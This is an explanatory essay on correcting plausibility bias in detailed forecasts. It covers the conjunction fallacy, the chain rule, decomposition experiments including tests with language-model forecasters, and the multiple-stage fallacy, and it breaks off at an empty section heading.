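# How readers can correct for the persuasiveness of detailed forecasts, and how well each technique works

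## Why does a detailed story about the future seem likelier than it is?

A scenario is a connected account of how future events might unfold. Governments and companies use scenarios in planning, journalists and analysts write them for the public, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe how very capable systems might arrive and what might follow. Each added detail tends to make a scenario more convincing, but it also makes the scenario less probable, because one more thing has to come true. Plausibility bias is the tendency to judge a detailed, coherent scenario likelier than it is. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1970s, mostly with statements of a sentence or two, and several techniques might correct for it.

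### The conjunction rule and the Linda problem

The conjunction rule of probability holds that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) illustrates the rule with a deck of cards, which has two red queens but four queens and 26 red cards. The rule applies whether or not the events influence each other. It also applies when nobody knows the true probabilities, so an experimenter can catch a mistake in a forecast without waiting to see what happens.

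In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them, although it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

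Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no error. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading. They had 119 other students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and the averages were 3.5 for the bank teller and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller. Then they changed the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The drop from the usual 80% or more suggests that misreading explains some of the answers, but the new wording may also have made the plain statement seem likelier. When separate groups rated the different wordings, mentioning feminism raised the average for the bank teller from 3.3 to 3.9, so a detail can apparently make a statement more plausible even when the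 statement doesn't assert it.

Statistical training helped somewhat. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy on the rating scale. Knowledge of the subject did not help. Practising physicians who ranked a patient's likely symptoms broke the rule in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed the problem to provoke the error, so the 85% is not a general error rate. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that the rate ranges from 10% or less for some pairs of events to 80% or more for others, and is higher when one event is improbable and the other probable. Marshall and Meins had British psychology students rate the Linda statements from 0 to 100, and found the error in 37% of one sample and 45% of another. The figure was 19% when students knew only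 Linda's name.

The version of the Linda problem most relevant to readers of forecasts shows each person only one of the two statements. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran this version in *Twin-2K-500*, as part of a long survey of 2,058 people in the United States. Some rated how probable it was that Linda is a bank teller, and others how probable it was that she is a bank teller and a feminist, on a scale from 1 ("extremely improbable") to 6 ("extremely probable"). The averages were 2.43 and 3.38. When the same people answered again in the survey's final wave, the averages were 2.52 and 3.35. Because each person rated only one statement, the result doesn't show how many people made the error. But the design closely matches ordinary reading, since someone who opens a detailed forecast sees only the detailed version, and nothing prompts them to compare it with the simpler claim it contains.

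Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with actual predictions. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and half the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 2.2% in the first group and 3.1% in the second. That July they put similar questions to 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that since each group saw only one statement,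 nobody can have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". He suggests that readers count the details their favourite futurist attaches to each prediction.

The two figures from Istanbul cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. The analysts who read about Poland may have overrated a good story, or those who did not may have underrated a rupture because they did not think of a way it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. The difference matters because in the second case the remedy is to raise the estimate for the event on its own.

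### From two statements to ten steps

The conjunction rule sets a ceiling. To find how far below the ceiling a scenario lies, one needs the chain rule:

P(A1 and A2 and … and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × P(A3 given A1 and A2) × … × P(An given all earlier steps)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. If each step in a scenario has a 90% chance once the previous ones have occurred, then out of 1,000 possible futures, the first step happens in 900, the first two in 810, and the first three in 729. All of the first ten steps happen in about 349, or 35%. The scenario's probability falls below 50% at the seventh step.

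The probability of A and B together is P(A) times the probability of B given A. Marshall and Meins describe the calculation as multiplying P(A) by P(B), which is correct only when the events are independent, meaning neither affects the probability of the other. A card has a 1 in 4 chance of being a heart and a 1 in 2 chance of being red. Multiplying these gives 1 in 8, but the chance of drawing a red heart is 1 in 4, because every heart is red. Steps in a scenario usually support one another, so later steps tend to be likelier given the earlier ones than on their own, and a reader who multiplies the standalone probabilities can get a result that is far too low.

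| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A reader who judges a ten-step story by how convincing each step feels will finish it about 90% confident if each step is 90% likely. To deserve that confidence, the story would need steps of about 99% each. This reader is an idealisation, but there is evidence that people err in this direction. Tversky and Kahneman report that, in earlier experiments on the multiplication rule, people generally overestimated the probability of a conjunction compared with the product of its parts. They add that scenarios favour a result produced by a run of likely steps over an equally probable result that can come about in many unlikely ways. The failure of a plan is a result of the second kind. In the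 ten-step story, something goes wrong 65% of the time, though no particular failure looks likely.

### The exact path and the outcome

A low product applies to the exact path, the scenario as told with all its steps. It does not apply to the outcome, the scenario's end result, which other paths may also reach. Suppose a journalist predicts that a finance minister will resign in March over a leaked budget, that a small coalition partner will walk out in April, and that the government will lose a confidence vote in May. Hardly anyone should bet on that sequence. The government might still be quite likely to fall that year, over a scandal or a pensions bill or some quarrel that nobody has thought to write down. The probability of its fall adds up all these routes:

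P(outcome) = P(exact path) + P(outcome by any other path)

According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *burdensome details*, a writer needs evidence for every detail they assert, but not for details they make no claim about, which "can be summed over".

The ten-step scenario has a 35% chance of happening as described. If its end result would still come about in 60% of the futures where the story breaks down, the outcome has a probability of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.60, or about 74%. If it would come about in only 5% of them, the probability is about 38%. The chain rule gives only the probability of the path, which is the minimum for the outcome. How much likelier the outcome is than the path depends on routes that the story leaves out.

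Readers can therefore make two opposite mistakes. They may feel sure that the government will fall and extend that confidence to the March resignation. Or they may multiply the probabilities of the steps, get 3%, and conclude that the government is safe. Similarly, disproving one detail rules out the exact path but may barely change the likelihood of the outcome, depending on whether the other routes to it also need that detail.

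### What counts as a successful correction

Researchers can test a technique for correcting plausibility bias by measuring whether it reduces logical errors, lowers confidence, or improves calibration and accuracy. A technique can succeed on one of these measures and fail on the others.

Logical errors are the easiest to identify with certainty. Probability theory rarely fixes the right number for a one-off event, as Tversky and Kahneman stress, but it does restrict how numbers may relate to each other. Someone who rates a flood caused by a California earthquake as likelier than a flood from any cause has made an error, whatever happens. But obeying the conjunction rule doesn't make estimates accurate, since someone who answers 3% to both questions obeys it, and so does someone who answers 90% to both. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, people estimated how many seven-letter words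 ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and how many with "n" in the sixth place. The estimates for "ing" were about three times as high, though every "ing" word has "n" in the sixth place. Correcting the ratio by a factor of three would remove the contradiction, but if only half of the words with "n" in the sixth place end in "ing", the right correction is a factor of six.

Researchers can easily measure whether a technique lowers confidence by comparing the estimates of people who used it with those of people who did not. Lower estimates are an improvement only if the original estimates were too high.

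A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Accuracy measures how close each forecast comes to what happened. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are not much use because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Assessing either calibration or accuracy takes many forecasts with known results, and a story about the next decade provides only one result, years later.

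A technique can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the evidence warrants 40% for an outcome and 10% for one exact path to it, but a reader believes 40% and 50%. A technique that halves every estimate leaves the reader at 20% and 25%. The reader is less confident but still makes the logical error of rating the path likelier than the outcome, and the estimate of the outcome, which was right, is now too low. Another technique might lead the reader to notice the error and fix it by raising the outcome to 50%, which leaves both estimates too high.

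Over-correction is the harm a technique does when it pushes an estimate below the warranted figure, or further below it. A common accuracy score squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event's real chance is p and a reader states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The reader's estimate affects only the last term, which grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Suppose p is 40% and three readers start at 80%, 40% and 10%. Halving every estimate moves them to 40%, 20% and 5%, so the first reader is now exactly right and the other two are less accurate than before. A study that reported only the fall in average confidence, from 43% to 22%, would not show that two of the estimates got worse. If the scenario warns of a real danger, the technique may harm the reader who ends at 5%.

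### The techniques

In decomposition, a reader splits a forecast into steps, estimates each one and combines the estimates using the chain rule. The frequency format replaces "with what probability" with "in how many of 100 cases", which sharply reduced errors in some of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. In a premortem, a person or team imagines that a plan or forecast has already failed and then explains why. Readers can also list the ways a scenario could fail. They can do this by following a consider-the-opposite instruction, which asks for reasons their own judgment could be wrong, or by unpacking, which means naming the separate ways something could happen. Groups can assign critics. In devil's advocacy, a critic argues against a proposal regardless of their own view, while in dialectical inquiry, a critic sets a full counter-proposal built on opposite assumptions against the original.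 In a red-team retelling, a critic rewrites the scenario so that the story breaks down or ends differently.

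## Does multiplying the probability of each step improve the estimate?

Decomposition applies the chain rule directly. A reader writes down how likely the whole story seems, then lists the steps that must happen for it to come true. They estimate the probability of the first step, then of each later step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. They multiply these estimates and compare the product with their first impression.

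Suppose a newspaper article describes how a new vaccine will reach the public by winter. The trial succeeds, the regulator approves the vaccine by summer, the government orders it and the factory delivers on time. A reader finishes the article thinking the whole sequence is about 55% likely. They then estimate each step, giving the trial a 70% chance of success, approval 85% if the trial succeeds, an order 80% if the vaccine is approved, and on-time delivery 60% if it is ordered. The product is 29%. The reader would not have noticed the conflict without multiplying, because 55% is lower than the estimate for any single step and so did not break the conjunction rule.

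For the story to have a 55% chance, four equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 86%. A reader who can't believe the steps are that likely has to lower their initial estimate.

### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested decomposition on 151 students at the Wharton School. They asked up to five questions with known answers, such as how many students dropped out of American high schools in 1969 and how many pounds of tobacco the country produced that year. About half the students answered directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and simple arithmetic turned their answers into an estimate. For the dropout question, these students estimated the US population, the percentage of the population in school, the percentage of those in school who were in high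 school, and the percentage of high school students who dropped out. Each percentage applies only to the group from the previous question, so it works like the conditional probability of a step in a scenario.

Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true figure by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and if the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. Students who decomposed the question did worse than the others in only one of 13 comparisons, and in nine they did better by more than chance would explain. Decomposition helped more on harder questions. In one group of 50 students, the typical error for the number of American families was 1.3 with either method. For tobacco it was 18.0 with direct estimates and 7.4 with decomposition. For the number of postcards that Philadelphia schools sent to a radio contest, it was 831 with direct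 estimates and 148 with decomposition, which was still too large for the answers to be useful.

Two of the researchers and another professor had written the smaller questions, without knowing the true answers, but someone reading a scenario usually has to find the steps alone. In a side test, 11 students who broke down two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 students who were given a breakdown, though the groups were so small that the difference could be chance.

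MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tried to establish when the method works. They suspected that it helps mainly with quantities that are both uncertain and extreme, because few people have a feel for millions and billions. For example, the 1975 article originally misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers cited the figure without questioning it.

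MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed the 1975 results together with those of a similar experiment that MacGregor and two colleagues published in 1988. For extreme and uncertain quantities, decomposition cut the typical error from 99.3 to 3.0 for the six from 1988 and from 18.0 to 5.7 for the three from 1975. For six other quantities it made no difference overall. The error rose from 1.8 to 2.3 for the five from 1988 and fell from 5.4 to 2.3 for the one from 1975. However, MacGregor and Armstrong defined the categories after the data had been collected, and five of the 16 problems from 1988 fell into neither, so the idea needed a fresh test.

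For that test they recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper, randomly assigned them to estimate directly or by decomposition, and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table gives the average error (geometric mean) for each quantity, on the scale where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
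| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |
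| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |

Decomposition gave better answers for five of the six large quantities and worse answers for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing one error by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from area, accidents and wheat.

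Most of the harm among the small quantities came from one problem, estimating Argentine immigration. People had to start from the population of the United States, and their typical guess at it was wrong by a factor of nearly two. They had some idea of the immigration figure, which was in the thousands, but had to calculate it from a number in the hundreds of millions. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition needs parts that are easier to estimate than the whole.

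People also rated how likely their answers were to fall within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. Those who decomposed expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Decomposition reduced overconfidence by about four percentage points because people's confidence fell by more than their accuracy did.

Readers also have to decide what to do with two conflicting estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated the same quantity by two methods usually settled on a figure in between. The reader of the vaccine article might likewise settle on 42%, halfway between 55% and 29%. That figure still contradicts their estimates for the steps, so it is justified only if they also raise some of those estimates.

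### Errors that point the same way

Decomposition works partly because errors in the parts can cancel out. If a reader overestimates five steps of a ten-step scenario by 20% and underestimates the other five by 20%, the product is only about 18% too low. When the errors point the same way, they compound. In an example from MacGregor and Armstrong, two components that are each 20% too high make the result 44% too high. With ten such components, the result is about six times the correct value.

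A persuasive story can easily produce errors of this kind, because the same vivid telling affects the reader's view of every step. Suppose the evidence warrants 75% for each of ten steps, but a persuaded reader gives each one 90%. The product should be about 6%, but the reader gets 35%. That is much closer than an overall impression of 90%, but the reader is unlikely to notice most of the remaining error because the arithmetic is correct. Setting the probability of every step too low compounds in the same way and leads to the multiple-stage fallacy.

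In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. He recommends decomposing only when the parts can be estimated more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He suggests collecting several estimates, or breaking the same problem down in several ways and reconciling the results. A reader could ask a friend who has not read the story to estimate the steps, since the story will not have influenced the friend's errors.

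These experiments concern quantities, such as wheat production, which someone can overestimate by a factor of a thousand. A probability can't exceed 100%, so nobody can overestimate a 30% chance by more than a factor of about three. MacGregor and Armstrong's example of an extremely small number is the chance that a person in the United States will die of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. The exact path of a very long scenario might be that improbable, but the vaccine story has a probability of 29%, so the large gains for extreme quantities give little reason to expect a large gain for it.

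### Judging a chain without multiplying

Experiments on compound events are closer to what a reader of scenarios does, because they test how people judge the chance of several things happening together. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases their judgments stayed too close to the probability of a single event.

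Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested both repeated and one-time events, some of them causally linked, like the steps of a story. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, all of which led them to overestimate the combined probability. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently rated the combination no more likely than its least likely part.

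These results could mean that people misjudge the steps or that they combine them badly. To separate the two, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used events whose true probabilities they controlled. In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, which held solid-coloured and striped marbles in various proportions. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes. On average, their estimates were three or four percentage points too high for single boxes and 17 or 18 points too high for pairs. Watching twice as many draws helped them rank the pairs correctly but did not reduce the overestimate, so the main problem was how they combined the numbers.

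Nilsson and colleagues suggest that many people take a weighted average of the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one:

estimate for A and B = 0.8 × the lower probability + 0.2 × the higher probability

Multiplying two probabilities below 100% always gives a result lower than both, which averaging can't do. In the second experiment, one box had 25% coloured marbles and another 85%, so the chance of drawing a coloured marble from both was 21%. Students working from memory estimated the two percentages at 34% and 78% on average. Multiplying those estimates gives 27%, close to the correct 21%, while the averaging rule gives 43%.

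In their second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They randomly assigned 41 students to two groups and let one group see their own estimates for the single boxes while judging the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs by eight points on average, compared with 20 points for those who relied on memory. Some of the students who could see their estimates apparently multiplied them, although nobody had told them to. The averaging rule predicted the answers better than multiplication for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates.

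Seeing the numbers did not help everyone. By the last round, eight of those 20 students broke the conjunction rule in fewer than 10% of their judgments, but six broke it in more than 90%. A reader who writes down a probability for each step of a scenario but judges the total by eye may therefore still be averaging. Multiplying on paper or with a calculator removes that error, but not errors in the probabilities themselves. Those were small for the marbles, which students had seen drawn dozens of times, but may be larger for a story about the next decade, whose steps nobody has seen happen.

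### Tests with language models

Testing decomposition on real forecasts takes many questions with known answers, and few people would answer the same hundred questions in 38 different ways. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do this easily, but they are imperfect stand-ins for human readers. The students in Basel had difficulty holding several estimates in their heads, which a model does not have to do. The researchers also did not first show the models a persuasive story and then try to correct its effect. Their tests can show whether breaking up a question improves forecasts, but not whether it helps someone whom a story has already convinced.

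In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions that were settled that December, after the models' training data ended. They asked each question with a plain request for a probability, and again with 37 variations on the request. They graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

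Asking the model to decompose the event worsened the score by 0.007 compared with the plain request. Asking for a Fermi estimate, which builds up a figure from rough guesses at its parts, worsened it by 0.008. Decomposition over time and a premortem each improved it by 0.008. All four differences could be chance, but the result for event decomposition is precise enough that an improvement of more than about 0.004 is unlikely. The best prompts asked the model to count similar cases, which improved the score by 0.014, or to start from how often such events had happened before, which improved it by 0.011. These two gains held up only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models.

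In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on six models. Only one, written by experienced human forecasters, had a clear effect in their main analysis. It worsened the score by 0.023, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction in the simpler analysis. The model had to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds. This prompt uses conditional probabilities but does not require the model to multiply a chain of them.

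This was a weak test of decomposition. The four models in the first study averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than always forecasting 50%. Some of the questions could also hardly be broken into steps, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature one week than the week before.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a gain from decomposition with newer models and more research. For each of 500 questions about events in late 2025, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions chosen to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast after seeing the results. The smaller questions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions,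 decomposition scored better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual 95% threshold. The gain came from better calibration, while the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not.

Gemini 3 Pro read the smaller forecasts and the research behind them as background, and nobody multiplied the forecasts together. GPT-5 had gathered most of that research two days after the research on the main questions. The extra information may account for the whole improvement. Bosse and colleagues ran the experiment to check that more effort led to better forecasts on their questions, so they did not need to separate the effect of information from that of decomposition. If the information caused the improvement, a reader will gain more by looking up how often a regulator approves vaccines after a successful trial than by guessing at each step.

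Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, compared explicit arithmetic with the usual practice of AI agents, which gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability. In their method, the agent calculates a starting probability, using a quantitative model where possible, such as one of share prices. It then converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by a factor for each further consideration. For example, a starting probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. A consideration that doubles the odds raises them to 0.5 (a probability of 33%), and one that then cuts them by a fifth lowers them to 0.4 (29%). These factors can raise or lower the probability of a single event, whereas each step added to a story can only lower the probability of the whole story.

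Cao and colleagues tested the method on 831 questions that were settled in April and May 2026. With the model GPT-5.4, the Brier score improved from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from one prediction market, from 0.103 to 0.087 on another, and from 0.127 to 0.092 on a third set. Two other models also improved on all three sets. The arithmetic may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also directed the agents to primary sources such as price data and company reports. But the agents did better with the adjustments than with the starting probability alone. They had to merge or drop considerations that shared a cause to limit correlated errors. A reader could apply the same rule to the steps of a scenario. The agents also recorded every factor, so once an event was settled, the researchers could trace which estimate had gone wrong.

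## When does multiplying the steps give a misleadingly low answer?

Readers who are persuaded by a story tend to give every step too high a probability, but readers who have learned to distrust stories can set the probabilities too low, and multiplication compounds that error just as quickly. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches too low a probability by multiplying many steps whose estimates are too low or not conditional on the earlier steps having happened. His main example was a forecast about Donald Trump.

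### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician who edited the news site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed what Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. According to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and bettors on prediction markets put his chance at 75%. He later won the nomination.

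Silver raised his estimate slowly. It was still 12% or 13% in early January, according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*. In a post-mortem that May, quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He also admitted that his early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. The election analyst Sam Wang agreed on that point in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016).

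The nomination is evidence against the 2% estimate but doesn't prove it wrong, since an event with a 2% chance happens about once in 50 tries. Someone who thought 2% and 12% equally good estimates beforehand should favour 12% by six to one afterwards, because the nomination was six times as likely on that estimate. The nomination is much weaker evidence against multiplying stages in general, because people remember this forecast for its failure and rarely review staged forecasts that turn out right.

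The position in late March is more informative because it isolates two of Silver's numbers. Trump had passed the first four stages, so a 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination. Bettors put it at 75%. The wiki entry concludes that a low starting figure may have been reasonable and that the error more likely lay in these later stages. But replacing 25% with 75% only raises the product from 1.6% to 4.7%. To reach 12%, the first four stages would also have needed probabilities of about 63% each. Bettors in March also knew a lot more than that Trump had passed four stages, so 75% is only a rough guide to what Silver should have written in August.

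### Steps that share a cause

Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a post by Yudkowsky that lists three errors behind such forecasts. The first is multiplying standalone probabilities instead of conditional ones.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a candidate is a passing fad, with a 30% chance of surviving each of six stages, and a 10% chance that he has deep support, with a 90% chance of surviving each. At the start, his chance of surviving each stage looks like 36% (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9), and multiplying 36% by itself for all six stages gives 0.2%. That is too low, because each stage he survives is evidence that his support is deep, which raises his chance of surviving the next.

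| Stage | Chance of deep support, just before the stage | Chance of surviving it, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| 6 | 96% | 88% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives 5.4%, about 25 times the first answer. A candidate that has survived the first four stages has a 74% chance of surviving the last two. So a forecaster can be right to say 5% at the start and 74% a few months later, having changed their mind only about which kind of candidate this is.

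Silver certainly knew that the probabilities had to be conditional, but Yudkowsky suspects that he still pictured the Trump of August trying to collect delegates in the spring, not a Trump who had just won a string of primaries. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see one, because they don't realise how much else they would have to revise. He offers no experimental evidence for this guess.

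### Cautious numbers, and how many of them

Yudkowsky also lists avoiding probabilities near 100% as an error. If ten steps should each get 95% but a cautious reader gives each 80%, the product falls from 60% to 11%. Each estimate is 15 percentage points too low, but the product is less than a fifth of what it should be. In general, if each of *n* estimates is a fraction *r* of the correct figure, the product is *rⁿ* of the correct product. Here *r* is about 0.84, and 0.84¹⁰ is about 0.18.

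The difference between 80% and 95% is easy to underrate because both mean "probably". An 80% chance of success leaves a one in five chance of failure, while 95% leaves one in twenty.

The answer also depends on how many steps the story is split into. A reader who gives every step 80% will put the same story at 51% if it is told in three steps, 26% in six and 7% in twelve. To stay consistent, a reader who splits an 80% step in two must give each half about 89%, and one who splits it in four must give each part about 95%. One way to check is to estimate two neighbouring steps together. If that figure is well above the product of the two separate estimates, at least one of the three needs to change.

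A sceptic can partly control the result by choosing the steps. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. Extra steps can also lower the answer by accident. Kaufman estimated his chance of being revived by cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of restoring them later. He found that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for some unlisted reason.

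People who have studied overconfidence may be especially prone to getting a misleadingly low answer. The 75% chance that bettors gave Trump in March corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being nominated at the convention. The wiki entry notes that those two figures would have sounded overconfident without a market price to back them, since events that people give a 90% chance tend to happen less often than that. Readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may also find a small product more convincing than they should.

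### Other routes, and too many of them

The remaining error on Yudkowsky's list is treating a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Trump avoided a convention fight in Silver's sixth stage by winning enough delegates in the fifth. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning a majority of delegates, and a 50% chance of winning at the convention if he falls short. He needs to win at the convention only if he has no majority, so his chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Multiplying the two steps would give only 25%. Yudkowsky thought this error had not mattered much in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen it elsewhere.

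There is a mirror image of the fallacy. Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can list many routes to it and give each a modest probability. If the routes are independent,

P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

Ten independent routes to an outcome, each with a 10% chance, give it a 65% chance overall. If each route's chance is really 2%, the total is 18%. Adding the ten probabilities gives 100%, which would be correct only if no two of the routes could happen together. Routes also often share an obstacle. A journalist may think of ten scandals that could bring down a government, but if each would work only by provoking a revolt in the ruling party, and such a revolt has a 30% chance, then the ten together can't exceed 30%. People rarely calculate the total. They say there are many ways for something to happen and leave the reader to conclude that it is likely.

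An example from Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, shows both errors at once. To survive the next hundred years alongside AI systems far more capable than people, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is sensible for that year and for every other. Multiplying a hundred of these 99% chances gives 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of disaster. Each step to survival is also a possible route to disaster, so when there are many steps, a small unconsidered doubt about each one determines the answer.

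### Defences of the method

Yudkowsky called Kaufman's cryonics calculation a ridiculous and egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied to each charge. He said he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, so his figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had thought it unlikely that simulating a brain would be too expensive, because a world that had come that far would have cheap and powerful computers. He had looked for other routes and found none that mattered, putting the chance of reviving the frozen body itself below 0.1%. He had also wanted the answer to be high, and before calculating he had fixed the probability above which he would sign up.

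Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched several surprising steps come true, and he took that as a reason to trust such forecasts less. He still thinks the method is good, citing its use by businesses to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. They estimate the share who continue at each step, which he reports works much better than guessing the final share. But a business can watch thousands of people pass through each step, while a reader of a story about the next decade has to guess the conditional probabilities.

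Defenders of multiplication can also point out that the chain rule is a theorem. If the steps are all necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is exactly right. So when Yudkowsky calls multiplication a "doomed methodology", he must mean that people can't supply good enough numbers.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of that claim. It argues that the missing routes matter less than critics suppose, since an outcome often does require most of the listed steps, and that the larger problem is that people underestimate how strongly the steps are connected. Broad assumptions, such as the idea that change often comes in sudden jumps or that society copes badly with strong incentives, can influence a forecaster's estimates for several steps that seem independent. If the first three steps happen against expectation, the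 forecaster should doubt these assumptions as well as the three estimates. Doubting the assumptions is hard without knowing what to replace them with. The essay compares this to a trader who loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against Boeing, even with a separate reason for each trade.

The author is 75% confident that these claims are largely correct, but admits to having seen no good evidence that staged forecasts come out too low in practice. Experiments on compound events mostly found the opposite error, in which people judged combinations too likely, but those people were not trying to multiply a long chain of conditional guesses. We therefore don't know how often readers who do multiply get answers that are too low.

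### Carlsmith's six premises

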